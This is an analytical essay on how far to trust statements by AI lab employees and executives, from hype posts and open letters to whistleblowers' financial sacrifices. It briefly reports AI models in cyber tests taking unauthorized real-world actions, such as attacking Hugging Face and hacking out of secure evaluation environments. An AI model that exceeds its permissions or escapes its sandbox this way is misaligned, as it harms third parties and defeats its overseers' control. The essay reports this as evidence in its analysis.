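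Two OpenAI insiders then tried to calm the hype. On Friday, January 17, Noam Brown, who works on the company's reasoning models, complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media". He saw good reasons for optimism but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain" and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence. On January 20, Altman asked his followers to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!" but also promised "some very cool stuff", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

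In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Brown was saying "low". He said there was too much excitement even though his company stood to gain from it, so his post deserved more weight than the teasers before it. Altman's request is harder to interpret. A chief executive with products on the way doesn't want customers to expect AGI and receive something smaller, so shortly before a launch he may be biased downward and give up little by saying "low". "100x" also has no unit, so nobody could tell afterward whether the advice had been right.

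Altman blamed the episode on "Twitter hype". That was partly fair, since enthusiasts had drawn the boldest conclusion, but they based it on his own staff's posts.

### Upbeat hints in 2026

The hints of 2026 differ mainly in how easily somebody could prove them wrong. Before OpenAI's September conference, Altman announced that the company had "found a new thing", a claim too vague to disprove. Eleti's question about an omni model at least named a kind of product, so readers can fault him if OpenAI never ships one, although he gave no date.

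According to *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Altman proclaimed in August that we are already in "the Singularity". The term usually means a point at which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. The hosts are hostile to such talk and may have summarized him more bluntly than he wrote. Even a careful version of the claim would be almost impossible to test, because people have never agreed on what they would observe if it were true.

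Some upbeat statements include claims that other people can partly check. Early in the year Roon, a pseudonymous poster long associated with OpenAI, wrote that AI now wrote 100% of his code and that he didn't miss programming. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that he had always loved programming but was "loving the new world even more". Both posts appear in a newsletter by thezvi, *AI #153*. Brockman reported a feeling, while Roon gave a figure for his own work that colleagues could contradict and programmers could compare with their own experience of the public tools. OpenAI sells coding tools, so the claim was good for business, but Roon risked embarrassment if he made it up.

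A staff survey is more informative still. *AI #191*, by thezvi, reports that in autumn 2026, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude, the company's model, to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. This prediction includes an event and a date, so anyone can check it later, though people may disagree about what deserves a Nobel. A survey can also reach employees who would never have posted. The other 42% didn't say they expected the discovery, despite strong financial reasons to be optimistic, so their responses are the closest to a "low" message in any of these examples.

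The newsletter's author instead agrees with Roon that the figure should have been above 95%. He thinks the discovery is clearly more likely than not, so nearly every employee should expect it. His argument is a useful warning against reading 58% as a probability, because the survey measures how many employees lean toward yes but not how strongly. If every employee thought the chance was 55%, all of them would answer yes.

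### Who gains from a hint

The most obvious beneficiaries of upbeat hints are shareholders, but a single post is worth very little to most of them. Suppose a hint raised OpenAI's valuation by 0.01%, a generous guess for one post. An employee with $700,000 in shares, as Andrew Ho had, would gain $70 on paper, and a founder with $1bn in shares would gain $100,000. The conflict of interest therefore grows with the size of the holding, so readers should discount an executive's hints more than an engineer's. Employees also benefit together from a general optimism that none of them could create alone. Owning shares may make a person sincerely more hopeful about the company, and a test of sincerity wouldn't detect that bias.

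Attention better explains why individuals post. A hint of secret knowledge quickly brings replies and followers, and a following helps someone who later looks for another job or starts a company. The employer also gets publicity it didn't have to write. If OpenAI announced in a press release that it knew how to create superintelligence, journalists and customers would ask for evidence and the company would have to answer, but it doesn't have to respond to a researcher's wistful post.

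Hints probably also help with recruiting, since many researchers want to be where the next breakthrough happens and can't inspect a lab's unreleased work before joining. They would learn more by asking a future colleague in private. Because that colleague would have to work beside them afterward, their interests are closer together, which makes an answer of "high" more informative.

The effect on fundraising is harder to judge. A large investor can ask to see results before committing billions, so it has little need for posts on X. Smaller investors, who buy in later or through funds, see less of the evidence and are more exposed to the general excitement. Hints may matter most to them around an IPO, when employees with shares would also most want a high price.

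### The case for the posters

Most employees who say they are excited probably are. They see progress before anyone else does, and many joined because they already believed in the technology. Branwen's explanation for the euphoria of early 2025 is that staff had watched the models get better, which is at least as plausible as a marketing campaign. But when an employee has been sincerely excited every week for three years, their latest post is no more informative than an insincere one.

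The best defense of employees who post vague hints is that they aren't allowed to say more. Reading a vague statement as the smallest thing that would justify it makes sense only if the speaker could have been precise. Kartik notes that the argument for full disclosure requires each speaker to be able to prove what he knows, and a confidentiality agreement removes that option. Suppose one employee knows of a breakthrough worth 0.9 on the scale, another knows of an update worth 0.3, and neither may give details. Both will write that they are excited, and a reader who assumes 0.3 in every case will badly underrate the breakthrough. A better estimate is nearer the average value of the news that would lead an employee to post.

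This defense excuses the vagueness but doesn't make the post more informative, since readers still can't tell the two employees apart. A confidentiality agreement also doesn't oblige anyone to hint. An employee who may not discuss a breakthrough can wait for the company to announce it, and the public mainly misses a few weeks of speculation.

Posters may also lose reputation if their hints keep failing. Readers sometimes punish overselling. In *AI #191*, for example, thezvi decided against a full report on a model called Muse Wonder because it had "proven to have been oversold". But that penalty fell on the product, and it depended on a release that people could try. An employee who writes only that the future is bright gives readers nothing to test in this way.

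Reputation works better for posters whose hints come before something readers can observe, such as a major release. The likelihood ratio from the previous section applies here, with "a release is coming" in place of "the speaker is sincere". Suppose a major release follows one week in five. If an employee posts excited hints in 90% of the weeks before a release and 80% of other weeks, a hint should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a release from 20% to only 22%. If another employee posts them in 60% of the weeks before a release and 6% of other weeks, a hint should raise it to 71%. These rates are invented, but anyone can estimate the real ones from an employee's old posts and the company's release dates.

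## Do alarming statements by serving staff and executives cost them anything?

An employee who writes that the company's product might kill everyone seems to hurt the company, while one who posts a cheerful hint helps it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an unflattering message deserves extra weight when it comes from someone who gains from flattering ones. That reasoning works here only if alarm is bad for an AI company, and many people think it is good for business.

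The best-known case of 2026 began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a similar thread. Nolan (2026) emphasized in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger and Marks both still worked at Anthropic.

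### Admission or advertisement?

Lawyers call a claim that harms the person making it a statement against interest. American courts sometimes accept secondhand reports of such statements, on the reasoning that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. A Fortune columnist reacted similarly to Hubinger, writing that his quick agreement underscored how serious the situation was. Newport found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation.

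Others think alarming statements help sell AI. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *AI will be massively deflationary* (2026), complained that even people who hate Anthropic "still mostly believe Anthropic's marketing", meaning the idea that its model Claude is a self-improving god. Hotz considers Claude "pretty good" and thinks the belief gives the company far more power than it deserves. If he is right, warning that a product could end humanity is also a way of boasting about how powerful it is.

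A related charge is that companies use fear to get rules that burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of doing this and blamed it for state regulation that he thought was damaging startups. A large lab can afford lawyers and safety testers more easily than a new one.

The third suspicion is that talking gravely about danger makes a lab look responsible. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about an article by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Unlike Hotz, the essay treats the danger as real and the labs as taking it too lightly. It also accuses Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using their older essays to marginalize people who warn of extinction. If that is fair, it counts against the marketing theory, because executives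 who believed that warnings of doom sold their products would have had little reason to play down the danger.

The journalist Derek Thompson, borrowing a line from the economics writer Noah Smith, asked why the industry markets itself by telling people that its product will make them economically worthless and might kill them. He also noted that Americans say they disapprove of AI more than of almost anything else. If the alarming statements are meant as advertising, they have worked badly on the general public. They may work better on investors, who care more about what the technology can do than about whether voters like it.

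Coxon seems to have accepted part of the marketing theory. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his equity vested. That defense makes sense only if people might suspect that an alarming post raises the valuation. Serving staff who hold equity can't use it. The suspicion was also timely, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO in June and Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion.

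A single alarming post or upbeat hint changes an employee's wealth very little. Few people would warn that the world might end to gain a few hundred dollars, or keep quiet to avoid losing that much.

The marketing theory explains only one of the two claims in Hubinger's post. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that the technology is powerful, but saying that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence implies that the company is failing at what it is supposed to do best. That would hardly appeal to customers or investors, and it also reflects on Hubinger, since alignment is his job. A safety lead who privately thought the danger was slight might still make the first claim, because fear of AI makes his team more important, but he would have much less reason to make the second.

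Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". People who trust the labs will take this to mean that those who see the most worry the most, while skeptics will point out that senior staff usually hold the most equity. Both could be true. Another possible explanation is that people who already worried about AI joined Anthropic early and have had time to be promoted.

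The cruder versions of the marketing theory require many people to keep a secret. Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, calls it "extremely implausible" that its leaders are deceiving staff about their mission while really chasing profit, partly because the company employs so many people who quit OpenAI in protest over that sort of behavior. He is defending his own employer, but his argument doesn't depend on his honesty, since such colleagues would plainly be hard to fool and quick to complain. He thinks it much more likely that leaders mean well but hold biased beliefs, or report things selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. An executive like that would pass any test of sincerity, but his warnings could still be biased in the company's favor.

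### Talking about a cost

The relevant cost of a signal is what the speaker expected to lose by speaking minus what he expected to gain. Hubinger's expected loss was probably modest. Amodei had signed a public letter about the pace of AI in July, so agreeing that the danger was real put Hubinger close to his boss's position. He did take some risk with the remark about having no plan, which no company would want a few weeks before a possible stock market listing.

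Hubinger's figure was also less unusual than it sounded. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Unlike Hubinger, the survey set no ten-year limit, so he was more alarmed than the typical researcher. But a reader can't tell whether he knows something secret or holds a somewhat more pessimistic version of a common opinion.

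Marks began his thread by saying he was posting in a personal capacity. This makes a statement less risky for the speaker, because the employer can disown it. He also said, in a passage archived by the newsletter The Code, that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely. His colleagues could contradict this claim, since it was about them.

Some insiders try to make their words more believable by saying what they would give up. An employee might write that he would happily burn all his shares for a slightly better outcome for humanity. But he still has the shares, and a colleague who cared only about money could write the same sentence, so the statement is cheap talk until he gives them up.

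Thomas addressed a related problem when other forum users asked whether Anthropic staff could judge the company's safety fairly while owning part of it. He replied that the value of his equity accounted for only a "tiny tiny fraction" of his bias, and that his social circle and a stable, high-status job mattered much more. He may be right, but he conceded that outsiders, given what they knew about him, needn't believe it.

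He made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. That is a real sacrifice, but it isn't a cost of warning anyone, since he would owe the shares whether or not he spoke. He also still has reason to care about the share price. Thomas says that Anthropic gives relatively early employees a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity. If such an employee has $100 in shares and pledges $50, the company adds $150 in shares for the charities. If the price then falls by a tenth, the employee loses $5 and the charities lose $20. Someone who cares about the charities as much as about himself therefore has two and a half times as much riding on Anthropic's success as before the pledge.

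Giving up the equity entirely would remove the bias, but it would also leave an insider with less to lose by warning. An employee with $5m in shares who publishes evidence that could ruin the company takes a larger risk than one with no shares. A reader can use this only if he knows whether the warning will raise or lower the share price, and people disagree about that for general statements about extinction. The effect is clearer for a specific warning, such as a report that a product failed a safety test, since almost nobody thinks such news raises a company's value.

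### What does a signature cost once the employer agrees?

In late July, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

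The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. A researcher could sign while believing that the time to slow down was years away or would never come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extreme danger, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected, for example, that "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of a test environment or the destruction of humanity. The newsletter's author replied that the wording was ambiguous on purpose, and that a demand to stop would have lost many signatures. The drafters asked for a smaller commitment so that more people would sign, which made each signature a weaker signal of grave concern.

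The employers further reduced the risk of signing. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI also endorsed it, and the company's signers included Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. After that, employees who signed were agreeing with management, and an ambitious employee with no opinion about AI risk might have thought signing would help their career. Employees who signed before knowing their company's position took more of a risk, but readers can't easily identify them from a list of names.

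Andrew Trask, a researcher, compared the names on the letter's website with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company on July 28.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may be more worried, but signing was probably also easiest there because so many founders had signed. The share who signed is a poor guide to opinion in any case, and it doesn't show that the remaining 96% disagreed. The totals include people in sales and accounting, Trask made his count soon after the letter appeared, and the organizers seem to have concentrated on well-known names.

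The number of signatures still shows that concern about the speed of AI development is widespread among insiders, which a single post can't show. If only a few unhappy safety researchers were worried, as a skeptic could argue before July, we would expect dozens of names. The letter had over a thousand, from people who train models and run research as well as people who study safety. Even if half of them signed to please a manager, about 600 remain. The signatures show little about how strongly any one signer feels.

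Some signers risked displeasing their own followers, separately from any risk with their employer. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy acknowledged that his "accelerationist followers", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, wouldn't like the decision. Roon, the pseudonymous poster who had cheerfully announced that AI wrote all his code, also signed. Both had an audience that liked optimism, so their signatures were closer to an unflattering message than a safety researcher's was.

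Other signers added comments that went further than the letter, so its careful wording no longer protected them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. People who find such improvements normally get credit for them, so this was an odd thing for him to say unless he meant it.

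According to thezvi, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only large American lab conspicuously missing from the list. If its management disliked the letter, a signature from an xAI engineer would have been more informative than one from Anthropic, and the absence of any may mean only that staff there had too much to lose by signing.

The letter probably also made later warnings less risky for the people giving them, since someone who speaks up after a thousand colleagues have signed is less likely to lose friends or a promotion than the first person to do it. When Hubinger and Marks posted in September, Marks linked to the letter and mentioned that he had signed. The next serving employee to express general alarm will give up even less, so readers can expect to learn less from the statement.

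### What have companies given up?

Executives can also warn without changing what they do. In September, Pachocki wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or other outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Critics find this hypocritical because nothing prevents a lab from slowing down by itself.

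A sincere lab might behave this way, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete to arrive first while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. If only one lab holds back, the race doesn't slow, because the others still gain as much from speeding up.

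So a lab that fears catastrophe has good reason to ask for a common rule and keep racing until it gets one. But a lab without that fear can make the same request, enjoy the credit, and expect governments to take years to respond. Because both kinds of lab would make the request, it is cheap talk. Gan's result shows that a lab can ask for a rule while racing without being hypocritical, but not that the lab is sincere.

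A pause in training looks more expensive, because expensive computers produce less and competitors catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026, after models in their cyber tests took unauthorized actions in the real world, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The companies were investigating those incidents, and Nolan suggests that the July letter and the growing concern behind it were part of the reason for these steps.

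Most of the cost of these pauses probably doesn't signal concern about extinction. A company indifferent to extinction would also want to stop and investigate after its software had broken into another firm, because it would face lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers if it happened again. Suppose that 90% of companies that care deeply about safety would pause after such an incident, and 60% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that a company cared deeply should raise that to only 39%. These figures are invented, but the pause would be strong evidence only if very few companies that don't care deeply would do the same. A pause that began before anything had gone wrong, or went on long after the investigation ended, would be much stronger evidence.

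The pauses didn't last long enough to provide it. At a briefing about a mathematical breakthrough, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. The news would have impressed investors too.

Safety work may not be a sacrifice. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Thezvi thinks moving resources into safety would be in each lab's own interest and would increase its sales. If they are right, spending more on safety is a good investment, and outsiders can't infer much from it about a company's moral motives.

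*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect short pauses. It models a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. In the model, a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster that reveals the danger, makes the labs more worried but leaves them under nearly the same pressure to finish first. A warning shot changes the race only if governments respond by changing what winning is worth, for example by making labs pay for the damage they cause. The summer's events fit this account, though the incidents were far smaller than the disasters in the model.

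### Why might a rival ignore a sincere warning?

A lab that finds evidence of danger may want to show it to competitors so that they can all slow down together. The competitors have reason to be suspicious, because the lab gains ground if it persuades them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this problem with two competing labs. Each has a private early warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behavior, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

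The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

An example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each lab 100. If both labs undertake the safety project, it costs each of them 5 and halves the chance of catastrophe. A lab that undertakes it alone also loses 10 to its rival, and cuts the chance by only a quarter. If both labs see evidence that the risk is 40%, acting together would save each lab 20 at a cost of 5. Acting alone would save 10 at a cost of 15, so neither moves first. The joint project is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, but a lab on its own won't start until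 the risk is above 60%. An agreement would need enforcement, because each lab would do better by racing while the other kept its promise.

The second result is that a lab can destroy trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing only its most frightening findings to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. A lab facing serious danger would send alarming results 90% of the time, and a lab facing mild danger could pick out its worst results and send those 60% of the time. Alarming results should then raise the rival's estimate only to 27%. If the rival could almost repeat the tests itself, a lab facing mild danger might try this just 6% of the time, and the same message would raise the estimate to 79%. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves.

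That condition is hard to meet, because a rival close enough to check can often build the same dangerous system. An outside evaluator that both labs trust might check instead, if its contract lets it report what it finds.

The public can sometimes check a warning too. Marks referred to models that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies". Those companies have their own records and no reason to protect Anthropic or OpenAI, so they could have exposed him if he had invented the claim.

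## What have departing insiders given up in order to speak?

Insiders who leave give up future pay, and until 2024 those who left OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned. By contrast, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs and their shares when they spoke up.

### What a departing insider can lose

The money insiders have already earned is mostly vested equity. Employees think of vested shares as theirs, and companies seldom try to take them back. OpenAI threatened to do so in its exit agreement, and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it is the best-documented case of an insider putting earned money at risk. There seems to be no record of an insider actually losing vested equity this way, and OpenAI says it has never canceled anyone's.

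Insiders who leave give up future salary and unvested shares. Business Insider reported in 2024 that OpenAI paid a flat base salary of $300,000 plus about $500,000 a year in profit participation units, its form of equity at the time. Leaving therefore cost about $800,000 for each further year that someone would have stayed. By 2026 stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5m per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Jacob Coxon gave up such pay when he left Anthropic before his first shares vested. A researcher who quickly finds a similar job loses much less than these amounts.

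Damage to careers is harder to assess. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three safety researchers in 2026, but it denies that their warnings were the reason. People who left OpenAI and then criticized it have mostly found good work. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, follows the people who signed the 2024 open letter by name. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, Jacob Hilton runs a research center, and Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Six others signed anonymously, four of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, and they may have had more to fear.

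A lab can also put pressure on its critics without firing anyone. Beth Barnes of METR, who used to work at OpenAI, listed informal pressures that discourage criticism. For example, a lab might be less keen to collaborate on research, or might make life difficult for the critic's colleagues. Such losses are real, but hardly anyone could document them.

No AI lab is widely known to have sued a former employee over a safety warning. Still, the legal risk worried 15 former OpenAI employees enough that they had Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represent them in June 2024. He told Gazetteer SF that he was examining "every legal option", including a suit against OpenAI.

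Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, took a different kind of legal risk in 2025. In a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he accused Sam Altman of lying to employees (Fortune, 2025). People normally make declarations in US federal court under penalty of perjury, so a false one is much riskier than a false post on X. Markov now works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

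Personal strain is the least documented consequence of speaking out. Kokotajlo admitted he was "a bit scared of media attention" but said his family was fine. Other insiders may have suffered much more and told only their friends.

### The agreement Kokotajlo refused

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and safety, specializing in forecasting AI development. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign exit paperwork with a non-disparagement clause, and he understood that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told the company he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

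Kokotajlo did not mention the agreement or the equity in his posts about resigning. Those details emerged on May 11, after a LessWrong user called simeon_c proposed that AI safety funders reimburse part of whatever he had lost, so that others would be more willing to refuse too. Asked for a figure, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that this meant his family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

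News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7m to $2m, according to AIWI. If both that estimate and the 85% figure are right, the family had at most about $300,000 to $350,000 in other savings.

Kokotajlo said he refused the exit agreement because he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticize OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

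Kokotajlo's sacrifice is easier to interpret than a resignation because he could have left, signed the exit agreement, kept his equity and stayed quiet. By refusing to sign, he risked all of that equity and gained only the freedom to criticize. He probably wasn't seeking attention either, since he didn't mention the sacrifice until somebody asked.

He could still have had a grudge or been mistaken about the company. Because he didn't yet know what he wanted to say, his refusal is better evidence that he had serious worries about OpenAI than that he believed any particular claim he made later.

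### What the exit documents said

Vox published Kelsey Piper's first article about the exit agreement on May 17, 2024. By Piper's account, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Altman posted that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He also said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

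Four days later Vox published the documents. A copy of the article on North County Cruisers quotes a termination letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units. In two cases the paperwork expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another representative wrote to a second employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

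Most departing OpenAI employees signed the exit agreement. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said he wouldn't be able to sell it in future tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Altman's claim that OpenAI never clawed anything back may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how much pressure employees were under. If almost everyone gives in to a threat, the company rarely has to decide whether to carry it out.

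Altman's claim that he didn't know is harder to accept. According to Business Insider, the documents included incorporation papers that he signed on April 10, 2023. These gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity, including the power to reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. Markov went further, saying in his declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". The signature shows that Altman approved the terms but not that he read them, so the accusation of lying remains an allegation. Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

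On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released most people who had already agreed to one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Piper said one of these agreements bound Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had just left.

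More than 500 people may have signed the old agreement, but AIWI counts only five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them from it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out how few had confirmed this. Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, noticed that OpenAI's email allowed him to criticize the company but not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he asked for permission before mentioning it.

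### Did he keep the equity?

Kokotajlo was prepared to give up his vested equity, but he kept it. He confirmed this before the end of May 2024. He had left in April, so the 60 days hadn't run out when OpenAI withdrew the threat. In 2026, Sobat was still introducing him as the man who "walked away from $2 million".

Owning units did not guarantee being able to sell them, because OpenAI decided who could take part in its tender offers. After the Vox articles, a spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that the company didn't expect this to change. But in at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2m worth, while current staff could sell up to $10m. Kokotajlo's holding, as estimated by the press, was slightly below the $2m limit.

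The evidence for Kokotajlo's sincerity is what he expected to lose when he refused, so it matters little that he was later spared the loss. If he had known that OpenAI would back down, his refusal would have been close to cheap talk.

Kokotajlo seems to have thought the money was gone. On May 11, before anyone outside had put public pressure on OpenAI, he wrote of "the equity I gave up" and asked people not to worry about his family. Hundreds of his former colleagues had signed the agreement, which suggests that many of them took the threat seriously too. But a LessWrong commenter thought the clawback wouldn't hold up in court, and Barnes, who had also signed, said it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. Kokotajlo could have seen some chance of getting his equity back.

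After OpenAI's reversal in May 2024, departing employees who declined to sign the standard paperwork no longer risked their vested equity, so refusing to sign became much weaker evidence of sincerity.

### William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI and worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He left in February 2024, spoke to major news outlets, and told the US Senate that September that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He gave up future pay at OpenAI and presumably some unvested units, but the amount is not public.

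When Saunders wrote on LessWrong about his work, another user asked whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement on leaving. *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, the thread that followed, shows that a former employee who had signed one could not safely answer, because the agreement itself was secret. One commenter there estimated that Sutskever might have had billions of dollars at stake in how he left and what he posted afterward.

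Saunders gained an audience and later a job at Anthropic. With his experience as an alignment researcher, he could reasonably have expected an offer from a rival when he resigned, so his net loss was probably well below a year's pay at OpenAI. That is still more than a current employee gives up by posting on X.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, who also worked on the Superalignment team. Most of what the public knows about his dismissal comes from his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against spies, particularly from China, and had sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He said the company gave him an official warning and, when it later fired him, told him the memo was why he was being dismissed instead of warned again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information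 by sharing a planning document with outside researchers, though he said he had removed the confidential parts. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

He was about to reach his first vesting date, with equity worth close to $1m. He says OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

Readers can learn little about his sincerity from his firing, because he didn't choose it and anyone who is fired has a motive to attack the company. He did choose to refuse and to send the memo, which he must have known could annoy his managers. OpenAI's later promise covered only vested units, so it probably did nothing for him. If his account is right, he permanently gave up close to $1m, while Kokotajlo, whose sacrifice people remember instead, gave up nothing in the end.

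Aschenbrenner has since done very well. He published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, and started an investment firm that bets on AI. A firm that charges 1% a year takes in $1m for every $100m it manages, so even a small one could bring in as much each year as the equity he turned down. He could hardly have counted on that in the weeks after he was fired, but an ambitious person might reasonably have expected to benefit somehow from being free to publish.

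### Working out the net cost

The net cost of speaking is the expected loss minus the expected gain. An estimate of it has to use what the person knew when they decided, so it should not count later recovery of the losses or later fame. It should include only losses that depended on speaking, which for Kokotajlo means his equity but not his salary. It should weight each loss by how likely it seemed at the time, subtract the expected gains, and compare the result with the person's total wealth.

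Kokotajlo's expected gains from refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement were probably modest. He was nervous about publicity and didn't know what he would say, and nothing suggests he expected to be reimbursed. But refusing may have helped his career outside the labs. One LessWrong user argued that signing such an agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading AI safety work, especially on policy.

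The table gives three estimates. The equity's stated value comes from press reports, and the family's wealth is calculated from that value and Kokotajlo's 85% figure. The other figures are guesses about how he saw his situation in April 2024.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value of the equity | $1.7m | $1.85m | $2m |
| What he thought it was really worth | 50% of that | 75% of that | 100% of that |
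| Chance of losing it | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Expected loss | $0.43m | $1.11m | $1.9m |
| Expected gains | $0.3m | $0.1m | $0 |
| Net cost | $0.13m | $1.01m | $1.9m |
| Family's total wealth | $1.15m | $1.71m | $2.35m |
| Net cost as a share of wealth | 11% | 59% | 81% |

The range is wide because the low estimate combines several unfavorable guesses, one of which is that Kokotajlo discounted the equity. If he did so because he doubted OpenAI's valuation, losing it cost him less. But he might also have discounted it because he expected AI to make money useless. Sobat reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 70%. This second discount doesn't make his refusal any less convincing, because someone only pretending to hold such beliefs about AI wouldn't apply it. If he had no doubts about the valuation, the low estimate should use the full $1.7m, which makes the net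 cost $0.55m, or about 28% of the family's wealth.

That would still be a lot of money to give up for the freedom to criticize a former employer, and few people without strong feelings about OpenAI would have done it. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another user asked whether he might have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. His uncertainty suggests that he wouldn't have given up much more, so people who cared less than he did would probably have signed.

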